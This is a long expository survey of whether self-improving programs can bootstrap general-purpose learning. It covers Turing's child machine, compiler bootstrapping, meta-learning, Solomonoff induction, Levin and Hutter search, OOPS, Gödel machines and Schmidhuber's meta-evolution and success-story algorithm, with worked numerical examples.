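# Can programs that write programs bootstrap general-purpose learning?

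## The question and the concepts it rests on

In artificial intelligence research, bootstrapping is the idea that a short program could write, find or train a better learning program, which would then do the same again, until the result could learn almost anything. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave an early and very simple version. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and doubted that the program would need more than about a billion binary digits. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would have needed fifty years to write it. As a quicker method, he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that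 bringing up the child machine would take part of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the labour of writing the adult mind directly.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to work. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He likened this to evolution, with the structure of the machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought it ought to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that fixes it. His 1950 proposal therefore already involved searching for the short program, a job that bootstrapping transfers from the experimenter to a program.

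Turing also needed a way to fill the blank sheets. He noted that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information the pupil receives is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted a second channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. A machine that starts with a short program can still need a very large amount of teaching.

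### The compiler comparison

Programmers already use one kind of bootstrapping successfully. A compiler translates a program from a language people can read into instructions a processor can execute, and programmers often write a language's compiler in that same language. McAllester's lecture slides, *AGI* (2020), list the historical steps: people wrote the first programs in binary machine code, then an assembler in binary, then a Fortran interpreter in assembler, then a Fortran compiler in Fortran.

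One step of this kind looks much like learning. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes adding \v, a new code for the vertical tab character, to a C compiler that was itself written in C. The existing compiler rejected the new source because it did not yet recognize \v. Thompson wrote the character's number, 11, into the source once, compiled it and installed the result. After that, the source could define \v as \v, because the installed compiler already contained the number. He called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

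But Thompson himself looked up the 11 on a chart. The standard build of GCC, a free compiler for C and other languages, shows how little a compiler gains just from compiling itself. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the build compiles GCC three times: first with whatever compiler the computer already has, then each time with the compiler just built. The last two results should be identical, and the build can check that they are. A difference indicates a fault, not an improvement. Compilers that compile themselves reach a fixed point almost at once, and each new ability comes from the people who edit the source code. A learner that bootstraps itself would have to come up with those additions on its own.

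### Learners, loops and biases

*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes a set of examples and returns a hypothesis, which is a rule for predicting the answer in new cases. The function can stay fixed while the hypotheses it returns change. Turing had already addressed the worry that a machine with fixed rules cannot learn. He answered that the rules that change are humbler and shorter-lived than the rules that govern the changes, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

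A program generator is any process that outputs programs, whether exhaustive search, evolution, a trained network or a language model. The seed program is the short, human-written program that a bootstrapping process starts from. An evaluator is the test or score that determines which generated programs are kept.

Meta-learning means learning a learning algorithm, or part of one, from many tasks. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes it with two loops. In the inner loop, a learner learns one task. The outer loop changes the learner according to how well it learned. Let θ be what the learner adjusts during a task, and ω be how it learns, such as its starting point or its method of correcting errors. For each task, the inner loop keeps ω fixed and finds the θ that gives the smallest error on the training examples. The outer loop looks for the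 ω whose resulting θs give the smallest total error on examples the inner loop did not see.

The outer loop thereby tunes the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 4 fit both doubling and steps that grow by one, so a learner that prefers doubling continues with 8, while one that prefers growing steps continues with 7. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) likens learning such a bias to learning a prior, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. In the popular algorithm MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), for instance, the outer loop learns only the inner loop's starting values.

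A toy case with numbers may help. The model has one parameter, *w*, and predicts *y* = *w* · *x*. Each task is a straight line whose slope the learner has to discover. It starts from *w* = 0, sees one example per step at *x* = 1, and finishes once *w* is within 0.1 of the true slope. The outer loop can choose among three update rules:

- the fixed-step rule moves *w* by 0.5 in the direction that reduces the error;
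- the tenth-error rule adds 0.1 × error × *x* to *w*;
- the half-error rule adds 0.5 × error × *x* to *w*.

The error is the true *y* minus the predicted *y*. On the line with slope 4, the half-error rule moves *w* to 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 and then 3.9375, finishing in six steps. The table gives the number of steps for three training tasks and for a later task that isn't used in the choice.

| Update rule | Slope 1 | Slope 4 | Slope −8 | Training total | Later task: slope 4, examples at *x* = 3 |
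|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-step | 2 | 8 | 16 | 26 | 8 |
| Tenth-error | 22 | 36 | 42 | 100 | 2 |
| Half-error | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 | never finishes |

The outer loop adds up the steps and keeps the half-error rule. With slope 1 as its only training task, it would have kept the fixed-step rule, which needs eight times as many steps on slope −8 as on slope 1. Hospedales and colleagues call this kind of failure meta-overfitting. What the outer loop learned on its source tasks does not carry over to the target tasks, which is relatively common when there are few source tasks. The last column shows that the half-error rule overshoots when the examples are at *x* = 3. It sends *w* to 18, then to −45, and further off with every step, while the tenth-error rule, by far the slowest in training, reaches 3.96 in two steps. The outer loop found the best rule for one family of tasks, but nothing in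 those tasks indicated that the family would change.

### Universal machines and short programs

Calling a seed program "short" requires a measure of length, and the usual one rests on a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine. Turing pointed out that, speed aside, one digital computer with a suitable program can do every kind of computation, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each. Bédard (2025) gives the formal version in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. One can number all Turing machines (idealised computers that follow a finite table of rules) as *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. A universal machine *U* takes a number *i* and an input *x* and returns whatever the *i*-th machine would return, so *U*(*i*, *x*) = *Tᵢ*(*x*). Python, Lisp and the video game Minecraft are all universal in this sense. Universality is therefore easy to achieve, but it is not an ability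 to learn. A universal machine can run a general learner if someone supplies the program for one.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Bédard's example is a message containing the first ten billion digits of π. Sending the digits one by one, at four bits each, takes 40 billion bits. A program that sums the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) fits on a few lines and produces the same digits given enough time, and the definition sets no limit on running time.

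The length of the shortest program that outputs a string depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal languages, there is a constant *c* such that every string's Kolmogorov complexity differs by less than *c* between them. The constant does not depend on the string because a single interpreter for one language, written in the other, can run every program in the first.

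The theorem offers limited reassurance about bootstrapping. The constant can be arbitrarily large, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns, and it matters most for short strings, which is what a seed program is supposed to be. One could design a language in which a complete learning system is a single built-in command, making the seed one word long. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, but that was a supposition about which languages are reasonable, not part of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover the work of finding a program, which, as McAllester remarks, layers of language can change a great deal.

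### Existence, findability, compounding

Arguments about bootstrapping often run together three claims, any of which could fail while another held.

The existence claim is that some short program is a general learner, or becomes one given enough data and time. Turing's hope for the child machine includes a claim like this. Hall thought it might well be right, though in 2007 he left open how many "digits of program" the ability to learn and grow would take.

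Findability is the claim that a process that is practical to run will find such a program. Even a short program can be hard to find. A program of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, about the size of a text message, but there are roughly 10³⁰¹ different strings of that length. Whether a search can succeed after trying only a tiny fraction of them depends on how likely the program generator is to propose good candidates and how much information the evaluator gives about programs that nearly work.

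Compounding means that an improvement makes later improvements larger or easier to achieve, as well as improving the current result. Turing compared this to an atomic pile, where a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below critical size and grows if it is above. He thought most human minds are subcritical, giving back on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical and did not claim to know. The toy outer loop above is subcritical, because a person wrote its three candidate rules and a second run on the same tasks would return the half-error rule again, no faster than the first.

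A machine that can build other learners will not necessarily build better ones. Hall imagines people building an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then build another at the same level, and so on, without any of them being better than the last. He also distinguishes speed from ability. The same mind on hardware a thousand times faster would get through far more work, but it may not be able to learn anything that the slower one never could.

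### What "general-purpose" could mean

"General-purpose learning" is also ambiguous. In its widest sense, a general-purpose learner can handle every computable task, meaning every task that some program could perform. Statistics has a similarly broad ideal called universal consistency, which requires the learner's error to approach the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows without limit, whatever the distribution of the data. A learner could meet this standard and still be useless in practice because, as Woerner and colleagues object, it guarantees nothing about how the learner performs after any finite number of examples.

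In a narrower sense, general-purpose learning means that a machine can learn whatever a person can. That was Turing's aim, and it is what most writers mean by general AI. It is hard to test, because nobody has a list of what people can learn, and it is not obvious that the list has no end. Hall treats the universality of human intelligence as a separate question.

In the third and most modest sense, which experiments can test, one learner handles many unlike tasks without being redesigned between them. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) takes as its example backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, which people apply to a wide range of problems without inventing a new method for each. Woerner and colleagues complain that the literature uses "general-purpose" loosely, and cite that paper as one that tested its learner on a single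 type of data. Their stricter notion, practical universality, requires that on every task in a given class, the learner's expected error never rises as it sees more examples and, with enough of them, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable. The class must also include tasks whose kinds of input or sets of answers did not occur in training. Their system, TAIL, was trained only on image tasks but could also classify text and audio, and it handled up to twenty times more categories than it had seen in training. However, all of these tasks were classification, and separate pretrained networks first turned the images, text or sound into numbers. How general TAIL is depends on how large a class of tasks one has in mind, so a claim of generality means little unless its author names the class.

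### Three positions

There are roughly three views on whether bootstrapping can work. The first is that universal search already achieves it in principle, by running all programs in parallel, with more time for shorter ones, until one passes a test. The second is that evolution, training or language models will find a general-purpose learner in practice. *AI-GAs* (2019) set out this approach as an algorithm that "bootstraps itself up from scratch", and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes it up again. The third, sceptical view is that self-improving systems make some early gains and then stall. Hall reports this view under the name "bootstrap fallacy" but rejects it.

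## The case that searching over all programs is already a general learner

People who think universal search already works in principle can cite theorems. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964, Leonid Levin a universal search method in 1973, and Marcus Hutter a solver for every well-specified problem in 2002. Each method can be described on a page, and no rival can beat it by more than a constant on the class of problems it covers. Jürgen Schmidhuber then designed two systems meant to shrink the constants. On this view, general learning is solved up to constants, and the seed program is a few lines long. Bédard reprints an abstract according to which Solomonoff's theory "formally solves the problem of sequence prediction for unknown prior distribution".

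### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff wanted to predict the next bit of a sequence without knowing what produces it. Suppose someone feeds coin flips to a universal machine as its program. A particular program *p*, which is *l*(*p*) bits long, then comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾. Solomonoff's prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

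The sum includes every program whose output begins with *x*, except those that only add unused bits to another program in the sum. To predict the next bit, the learner compares *M*(*x*0) with *M*(*x*1), where *x*0 is *x* followed by a 0, and predicts whichever bit gives the larger value.

*On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* relates this prior to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the data, and Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest. *M* includes all the explanations that fit and gives the shorter ones more weight. In the earlier example of 1, 2, 4, if the shortest program for doubling is three bits shorter than the shortest for steps that grow by one, doubling gets eight times the weight, and the learner favours 8 over 7 as the next number.

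For a sequence that some program generates, the guarantee is easy to prove. If the program is *l* bits long, it alone contributes 2⁻ˡ to *M* for every opening stretch of the sequence, so *M* never falls below 2⁻ˡ. Whenever the learner predicts a bit wrongly, the true bit had at most half the weight, so *M* falls by half or more. *M* starts at no more than 1 and can therefore halve at most *l* times. A learner that uses *M* thus makes at most 1,000 mistakes on an endless sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, without being told which program it is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a bound of the same form, with about 1.39 errors per bit. By the invariance theorem, switching to a different universal machine changes the bound only by a constant.

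A similar guarantee holds when any computable probability distribution μ generates the bits at random. At each step, *M*'s error is the squared difference between the probability it gives the next bit and the probability μ gives it. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of these errors over all time is at most ½ ln 2 · *K*(μ), plus a constant, where *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero.

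No program can compute *M*, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print *x*, and some run forever without it ever becoming clear whether they will. Running more programs for longer gives better lower bounds on *M*, but there is no way to tell how far off they are. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore treats Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. The theory establishes how much data an ideal learner needs, but not how much computing time.

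### Levin's universal search

Levin's method can actually run, and it applies wherever a fast test can recognise a solution. In factoring, for example, the test is to multiply the proposed factors and compare the result with the original number. The method can also serve as a learner if the test is whether a program reproduces the data seen so far. Whatever the program prints after that data is the prediction.

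Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

1. Start with phase *i* = 1.
2. In phase *i*, run every program *p* shorter than *i* bits for 2ⁱ · 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ steps, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's time.
3. Test whatever the programs output, and stop if an output passes.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to *i* and go back to step 2.

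If some program *p* solves the problem, the search finds a solution within about 2ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ times the time it takes to run *p* and check its answer. For example, a solver that is 20 bits long and needs a million steps gets 2ⁱ⁻²⁰ steps in phase *i*, which first exceeds a million in phase 40. That phase takes at most 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 10¹², and all the earlier phases together take no more than that.

The factor 2ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so theorists call it a constant. The table shows its effect for solvers that need a million steps, ignoring the small factor for repeated phases.

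| Length of solver | Steps | At 10⁹ steps a second | At 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10¹² | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 40 bits | 10¹⁸ | 35 years | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 10²⁴ | 36 million years | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years | 40 billion years |

For a solver 100 bits long, which is less space than the word "bootstrapping" takes up in a text file, the factor is about 10³⁰.

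Universal search contains a kind of bootstrapping, because it already runs every better search method as one of its candidates. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi described a cruder variant that lists all programs and gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. A 20-bit program is more than a million places down the list, so the search is slower than that program by a factor of at least 2 to the power of a million. But Hutter noticed that the phased version of Levin's search is itself a program on the list. The crude search runs this phased search at regular intervals, and so is at most a fixed factor slower than it. However, universal search doesn't give better methods any more time after they have proved useful.

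### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's search is of little use if checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. The textbook method takes about 2*n*³ steps and a known faster one about *n*²·⁸¹, and nobody knows whether some undiscovered method needs only about *n*² log *n*. Hutter's algorithm would take at most five times as long as such a method, plus some additive terms, provided that a proof of the method's correctness and speed exists, even if nobody knows the method or the proof in advance.

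The algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem, which may be a slow program that solves it, and an input *x*. It then runs three processes in parallel:

- The prover gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for any that show that some program *p* meets the specification and takes at most *t*(*x*) steps. It puts each such program on a list with its time bound.
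- The timer, also with 10%, works out the listed time bounds for the actual input and keeps track of the lowest.
- The runner gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, changing to a better program between rounds if there is one, until a program finishes.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. Because of the proofs, the runner can trust any answer it gets. For every provably correct program *p* with a provable time bound *t*, Hutter's theorem then gives

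total time ≤ 5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · (time to compute *t*(*x*)) + *c*

Hutter later told Schmidhuber that the 5 can come as close to 1 as one likes. The large constants are *d* and *c*, for which Hutter gives formulas. The constant *d* is 40 · 2ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾⁺ˡ⁽ᵗ⁾, so it doubles with each bit added to the program or its time bound. If the proof is *m* bits long, *c* is 40 · 2ᵐ⁺¹ times a term that grows with *m*². For a 1,000-bit proof, *c* is above 10³⁰² steps even without that term. Hutter called the bounds "tremendous" and said that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which include much of what people mean by learning.

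Hutter's algorithm is still good support for the claim that a short general solver exists. It is a fixed scheduler plus the problem's specification, so it is barely longer than the specification. On large enough inputs, it also takes at most 5 times as long as any provably correct program with a quickly computable time bound. Hutter concluded that a longer program may save some steps but cannot make running time grow more slowly with problem size.

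AIXI, also by Hutter, extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. At each step it considers possible sequences of actions, predicts the rewards of each with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Schmidhuber gives an example of why prediction matters. On the *n*-th trial, one box contains 100*n* francs and another 2ⁿ. The first box is better for nine trials, so a search for the policy that has worked best so far will choose that box again on the tenth, when it holds 1,000 francs and the other holds 1,024. A good predictor would have worked out the pattern. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and even a time-limited version takes about *t* · 2ˡ steps per action, where *l* is the maximum length of the programs it considers and *t* is their maximum running time.

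### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

None of these methods gets faster at later problems by solving earlier ones. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* presents a universal search, called OOPS, that tries to do this. OOPS works through a sequence of tasks and looks for one program that solves all of them so far.

OOPS builds programs from instructions, called tokens, each with a probability. It runs a program while still writing it. When execution reaches the end of the unfinished program, called a prefix, OOPS tries the possible next tokens in turn. A prefix may run for no longer than its probability times the current time limit. When that time runs out or an error occurs, OOPS restores the memory to its earlier state and tries another token. If no prefix succeeds, OOPS doubles the time limit.

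Some tokens change the probabilities of later tokens. A prefix can therefore change how the search continues it, for instance by making the instructions of an old solution more likely. These changes apply only to continuations of that prefix, and OOPS undoes them when it backtracks. This allows a long program to be fairly probable, which would be impossible if every additional bit halved the probability.

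After solving a task, OOPS freezes the solution in memory, where later programs can read it but not alter it. They can call it, copy it and edit the copy, or use it to adjust the search's probabilities. This reuse is an early form of what is now called library learning. On the next task, OOPS spends half its time trying to extend the latest frozen program. It tests these extensions only on the new task, because the frozen program already solves the old ones without running any of the added code. In the other half, it writes programs from scratch and tests them on every task so far.

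If a program with probability *P* solves the current tasks in *k* steps, a search that divides its time exactly according to probability would need up to *k*/*P* steps. Schmidhuber proved that OOPS needs at most 8*k*/*P* steps, apart from hardware overhead. Splitting the time between extensions and new programs, doubling the time limit, and restoring the memory each add a factor of two.

Schmidhuber chose the Towers of Hanoi for the experiment. The player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program can generate it by moving the upper *n* − 1 disks out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the others on top of it. OOPS used a universal language with a little over 70 instructions, including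 one to move a disk and two to swap the roles of pegs. After a week on an ordinary PC, it had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks.

Schmidhuber then started it on an easier set of tasks. For each *n* up to 30, it had to write *n* ones followed by *n* twos. These strings form the simple formal language 1ⁿ2ⁿ. The table shows the whole run on a 1.5 GHz PC.

| Total steps | Approximate time | Result |
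|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | under a second | 1ⁿ2ⁿ for *n* = 1 |
| 10⁷ | 10 seconds | *n* = 2, by extending the old code |
| 10⁸ | 1 minute | *n* = 3, by extending it again |
| 3 × 10⁹ | under an hour or so | *n* = 4 and 5, with long and clumsy code |
| 3.07 × 10¹⁰ | 0.3 days | a new recursive program of five tokens, which solves *n* = 6 and then all the rest |
| 2.6 × 10¹¹ | over a day | Hanoi with two disks |
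| 5.41 × 10¹¹ | 3 days | a ten-token program for three disks, which turns out to work for any number |
| 6.79 × 10¹¹ | 4 days | Hanoi up to 30 disks, with the same program |

OOPS tested about 94 billion prefixes in total. Roughly the last quarter of the increase in running time came from carrying out a billion moves, not from search.

The Hanoi program makes use of the recursive 1ⁿ2ⁿ solver without calling it. Its first three tokens push the number 3, reduce it to 2 and raise the probability of every instruction in frozen program number 2, which is that solver. This makes the instructions for defining a procedure and making it call itself much more likely, and the other seven tokens use them to write the Hanoi recursion. The full program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, while the seven essential tokens on their own would have had 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Schmidhuber put the speed-up at "a factor of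 1000 or so", which meant days of search instead of years. He calculated this from the probabilities; nobody ran the slower search.

### The Gödel machine

OOPS can change its probabilities, but it cannot replace its scheduler, which a person wrote. The machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* can rewrite any part of its own code, provided it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The initial code contains an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the initial code itself, along with the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, for the same reason that some programs can print their own source code. The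 initial code also includes a utility function, such as the machine's expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

The proof searcher is a version of Levin's search. Its candidates are short programs that write proofs, and it gives each one time in proportion to its probability. To build a proof, a program can only add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, add a theorem recording what the machine has just observed in its own memory, or delete theorems to save space. None of these operations can introduce an invalid step. The programs also write candidate rewrites of the machine's code.

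The switch rule compares running the rewrite now with keeping the current code and continuing to search. The machine runs the rewrite only when it has proved that this has higher utility. Suppose a modest speed-up is ready but would use up the time needed to find a much better rewrite. The value of waiting then includes the better rewrite, so the machine cannot prove that it should accept the modest one, assuming its axioms lead to no false theorems. Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal in this sense. The proof must also account for what the new code will later do to itself, so he sees no need for a separate level that learns how to learn, or another above it.

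"Globally optimal" is relative to the machine's utility function, axioms, resources and initial searcher. It doesn't mean the machine has found the best possible program, or that it will ever rewrite itself. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore useful rewrites whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people are no better off in such cases. But people routinely adopt changes that have worked in tests, without proof that they are beneficial, which weakens his reply.

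### Attempts to build one

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine as of December 2026. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with a researcher who was trying to build one at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. Steunebrink had written a system called Sleight, which lets a running program inspect and change its own code and internal state, with about 50 million opportunities to do so each second on a desktop computer. He considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working on how to describe the system's rules of operation within a program that the system itself runs, and saw possible hurdles in Löb's theorem, which limits how far a proof system can trust itself. He also doubted that one could start an "ultimate algorithm" and just wait. He expected people to have to raise such systems with tests and corrections, much as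 Turing had proposed for the child machine.

Several recent systems are named after the Gödel machine but leave out the proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) has a coding agent edit its own code and uses experiments to decide whether the new version performs better, on the grounds that proving most changes beneficial is "impossible in practice". Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change when statistical tests support it, and limit the probability of ever accepting one that isn't an improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed self-improving systems built on language models and found that practical systems have all replaced the original guarantees with statistical approximations.

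Schmidhuber co-authored the system closest to the original idea. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) judge a coding agent by how well its descendants perform, not just by its own score. They proved that knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that proofs use no resources, that every self-modification uses exactly one unit, that tests are repeatable, and that only the final agent counts. But the original machine had only one life and had to use its own resources to search for proofs, and its theorem was meant to handle those difficulties. The Huxley-Gödel Machine as built can also only estimate the measure.

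According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), no procedure can reliably certify improvements for programs in general, though guarantees are possible if the evaluations are bounded and the number of proposals is finite. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's theorem, which doesn't require his machine to recognise every improvement, but it means that a proof requirement will always exclude some good changes. Better theorem provers would find more of the proofs that exist, but someone would still have to supply axioms about the environment from which a gain in, say, programming ability could be proved.

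### Can learned bias shrink the constants?

The obvious objection is that the constant factors are enormous, and Schmidhuber agrees. He puts the typical slowdown of Levin's and Hutter's methods far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and wrote that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe. But he argues that a system can reduce these constants with experience.

Suppose the solver for a hard problem is 1,000 bits long and needs a million steps to run. A direct search would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps. If a teacher instead sets fifty tasks in a row, each needing only 20 new bits once the earlier solutions are available, each search takes about 10¹² steps. All fifty take about 5 × 10¹³ steps, which is less than a day at a billion steps a second. Search time grows exponentially with the most new bits any single task needs, rather than with the length of the final program. The objection therefore fails if a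 teacher can arrange such tasks all the way to a general learner.

The Hanoi experiment is evidence for one such jump. A probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to a program of about 44 bits, and 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to one of about 33, so practice on 1ⁿ2ⁿ saved about 11 bits. This gain from experience came from a general mechanism, and the resulting solver works for any number of disks. Trying to reuse old solutions also carries little risk, because OOPS's factor of 8 still holds if they turn out to be useless.

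However, Schmidhuber acknowledges that people supplied much of the bias. He gave OOPS the disk-moving instruction and a convenient numbering of the pegs, and raised the probabilities of the instructions that these tasks would need. He also chose to teach recursion before a problem that has a recursive solution. He calculated that if someone with hindsight removed all but the seven instructions in the essential part of the Hanoi program, the program's probability would rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (about 20 bits), and OOPS could solve the ten-disk problem in less than an hour without any training. A person's choice of instructions would then have saved 24 bits, compared with 11 from learning.

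One jump is also weak evidence of compounding. On the formal-language tasks, the recursive solver gained nothing from the five solutions before it. OOPS started afresh once extending the old code would have taken longer. Schmidhuber expected that as frozen programs accumulated, finding and editing the useful parts would become harder, and that later programs would have to contain knowledge about how to use earlier ones. The experiment had only two families of tasks, too few to test this.

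Whether old solutions help depends on how the tasks are related. Most pairs of strings share no information, so the solution to one arbitrary problem is usually useless for another. The "no free lunch" theorems similarly show that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Schmidhuber answers that real problems are not a uniform sample, and that teachers in particular set tasks with similar solutions. This is reasonable, but it means that the learner's success depends partly on the teacher. OOPS does not invent easier tasks on the way to a hard one, and Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen sequence can take longer than working on the final task directly.

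The Gödel machine is another way to reduce the constants. It switches to a faster version of its own searcher once it proves that the switch is useful. According to *Gödel Machines*, it can remove any slowdown whose removal is provably useful. But the original searcher has to find the first such proof, and it is still slow. If the shortest program that writes the proof is 100 bits long, the factor of 10³⁰ applies to the search for the first improvement, unless someone has given the machine a better starting bias.

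Faster hardware helps only a little, because a thousandfold increase in speed adds only about ten bits to the length of program the search can find in the same time. Schmidhuber estimated that on a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of computation, OOPS might take one minute to find a program of 200 additional bits that runs for 10²⁰ steps. A program of 300 additional bits would remain out of reach for centuries, so even on that machine each new solution would have to add fewer than 300 bits to what the system had already learned.

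## The case for letting evolution, training or a language model design the learner

Because blind search cannot reach long programs, researchers who expect to actually find a general learner use guided search. They start from programs that work a little, alter them, and keep the alterations that raise the score. If a 300-bit program's score rose with every correct bit, a search could flip the bits one at a time and finish after at most 300 tests. If the score rose only when all 300 bits were right, the search might need 10⁹⁰ tests. Supporters of guided search argue that general learners are closer to the first case, and their main evidence is that evolution produced one.

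### Evolving the programs that do the evolving

Genetic programming evolves code by scoring a pool of programs and making new ones from the best, either by mutation (random edits) or by crossover (exchanging pieces between two programs). In 1986 Schmidhuber and two collaborators used it to evolve programs for simple tasks. Schmidhuber recalled in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994) that he soon wanted to improve mutation and crossover too, since people had written them and they never changed. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), he proposed using genetic programming to improve them.

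He called the scheme meta-evolution. It builds a growing hierarchy of pools of programs, in which each pool is the outer loop for the one below it. Programs in the bottom pool solve tasks. Programs in the second pool take those programs as input, return altered versions, and are rewarded according to how well the altered versions perform. Programs in the third pool alter those in the second, and so on without limit.

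Schmidhuber argues in his thesis that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning, so a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. He implemented a simple language that could extend itself, but conceded that the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available machines were far too weak. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) estimates that computing then cost about 10⁸ times as much as it does now.

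A second difficulty, which cheaper computing doesn't remove, is that a program three levels up gets feedback only after the programs it produces have changed other programs and those have attempted tasks. This makes good and bad changes hard to tell apart. In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds (2001) evolved the variation operators alongside the programs they act on, and tested the method on the parity problem (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones). He found that it works only if the language for writing operators preserves the variety in the pool of programs.

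### Keeping only the changes that pay

Schmidhuber came to think that separate levels were unnatural. By 1994 he had replaced them with a single agent that can change its own policy, the set of probabilities it uses to pick its next instruction. Some instructions do arithmetic or act on the environment. Others raise or lower the probability of an instruction at some point in the program, including instructions that modify the policy.

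*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) uses a fixed rule outside the agent's policy to decide which changes to the policy to keep. The agent has one life, its clock never resets, and time spent learning counts like any other time.

1. The agent acts. Before changing any part of its policy, it saves the old values.
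2. At an evaluation, it works out its average reward per unit of time since the latest surviving checkpoint. It compares this with the average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of its life if there is none.
3. If the more recent average is higher, the changes stay, and the agent records the current time and total reward as a new checkpoint.
4. Otherwise it restores the policy as it was at the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint, and returns to step 2.

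If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*, and *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ are the surviving checkpoints, the rule guarantees that

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₖ))/(*t* − *t*ₖ)

Here is an invented example in which the agent makes one change after each evaluation.

| Time | Total reward | Averages compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | none yet | first checkpoint, then change A |
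| 200 | 30 | 0.2 since A, 0.15 since the start | A stays, then change B |
| 300 | 45 | 0.15 since B, 0.175 since A | the agent undoes B, keeps A, then makes change C |
| 400 | 85 | 0.4 since C, 0.25 since A | C stays |

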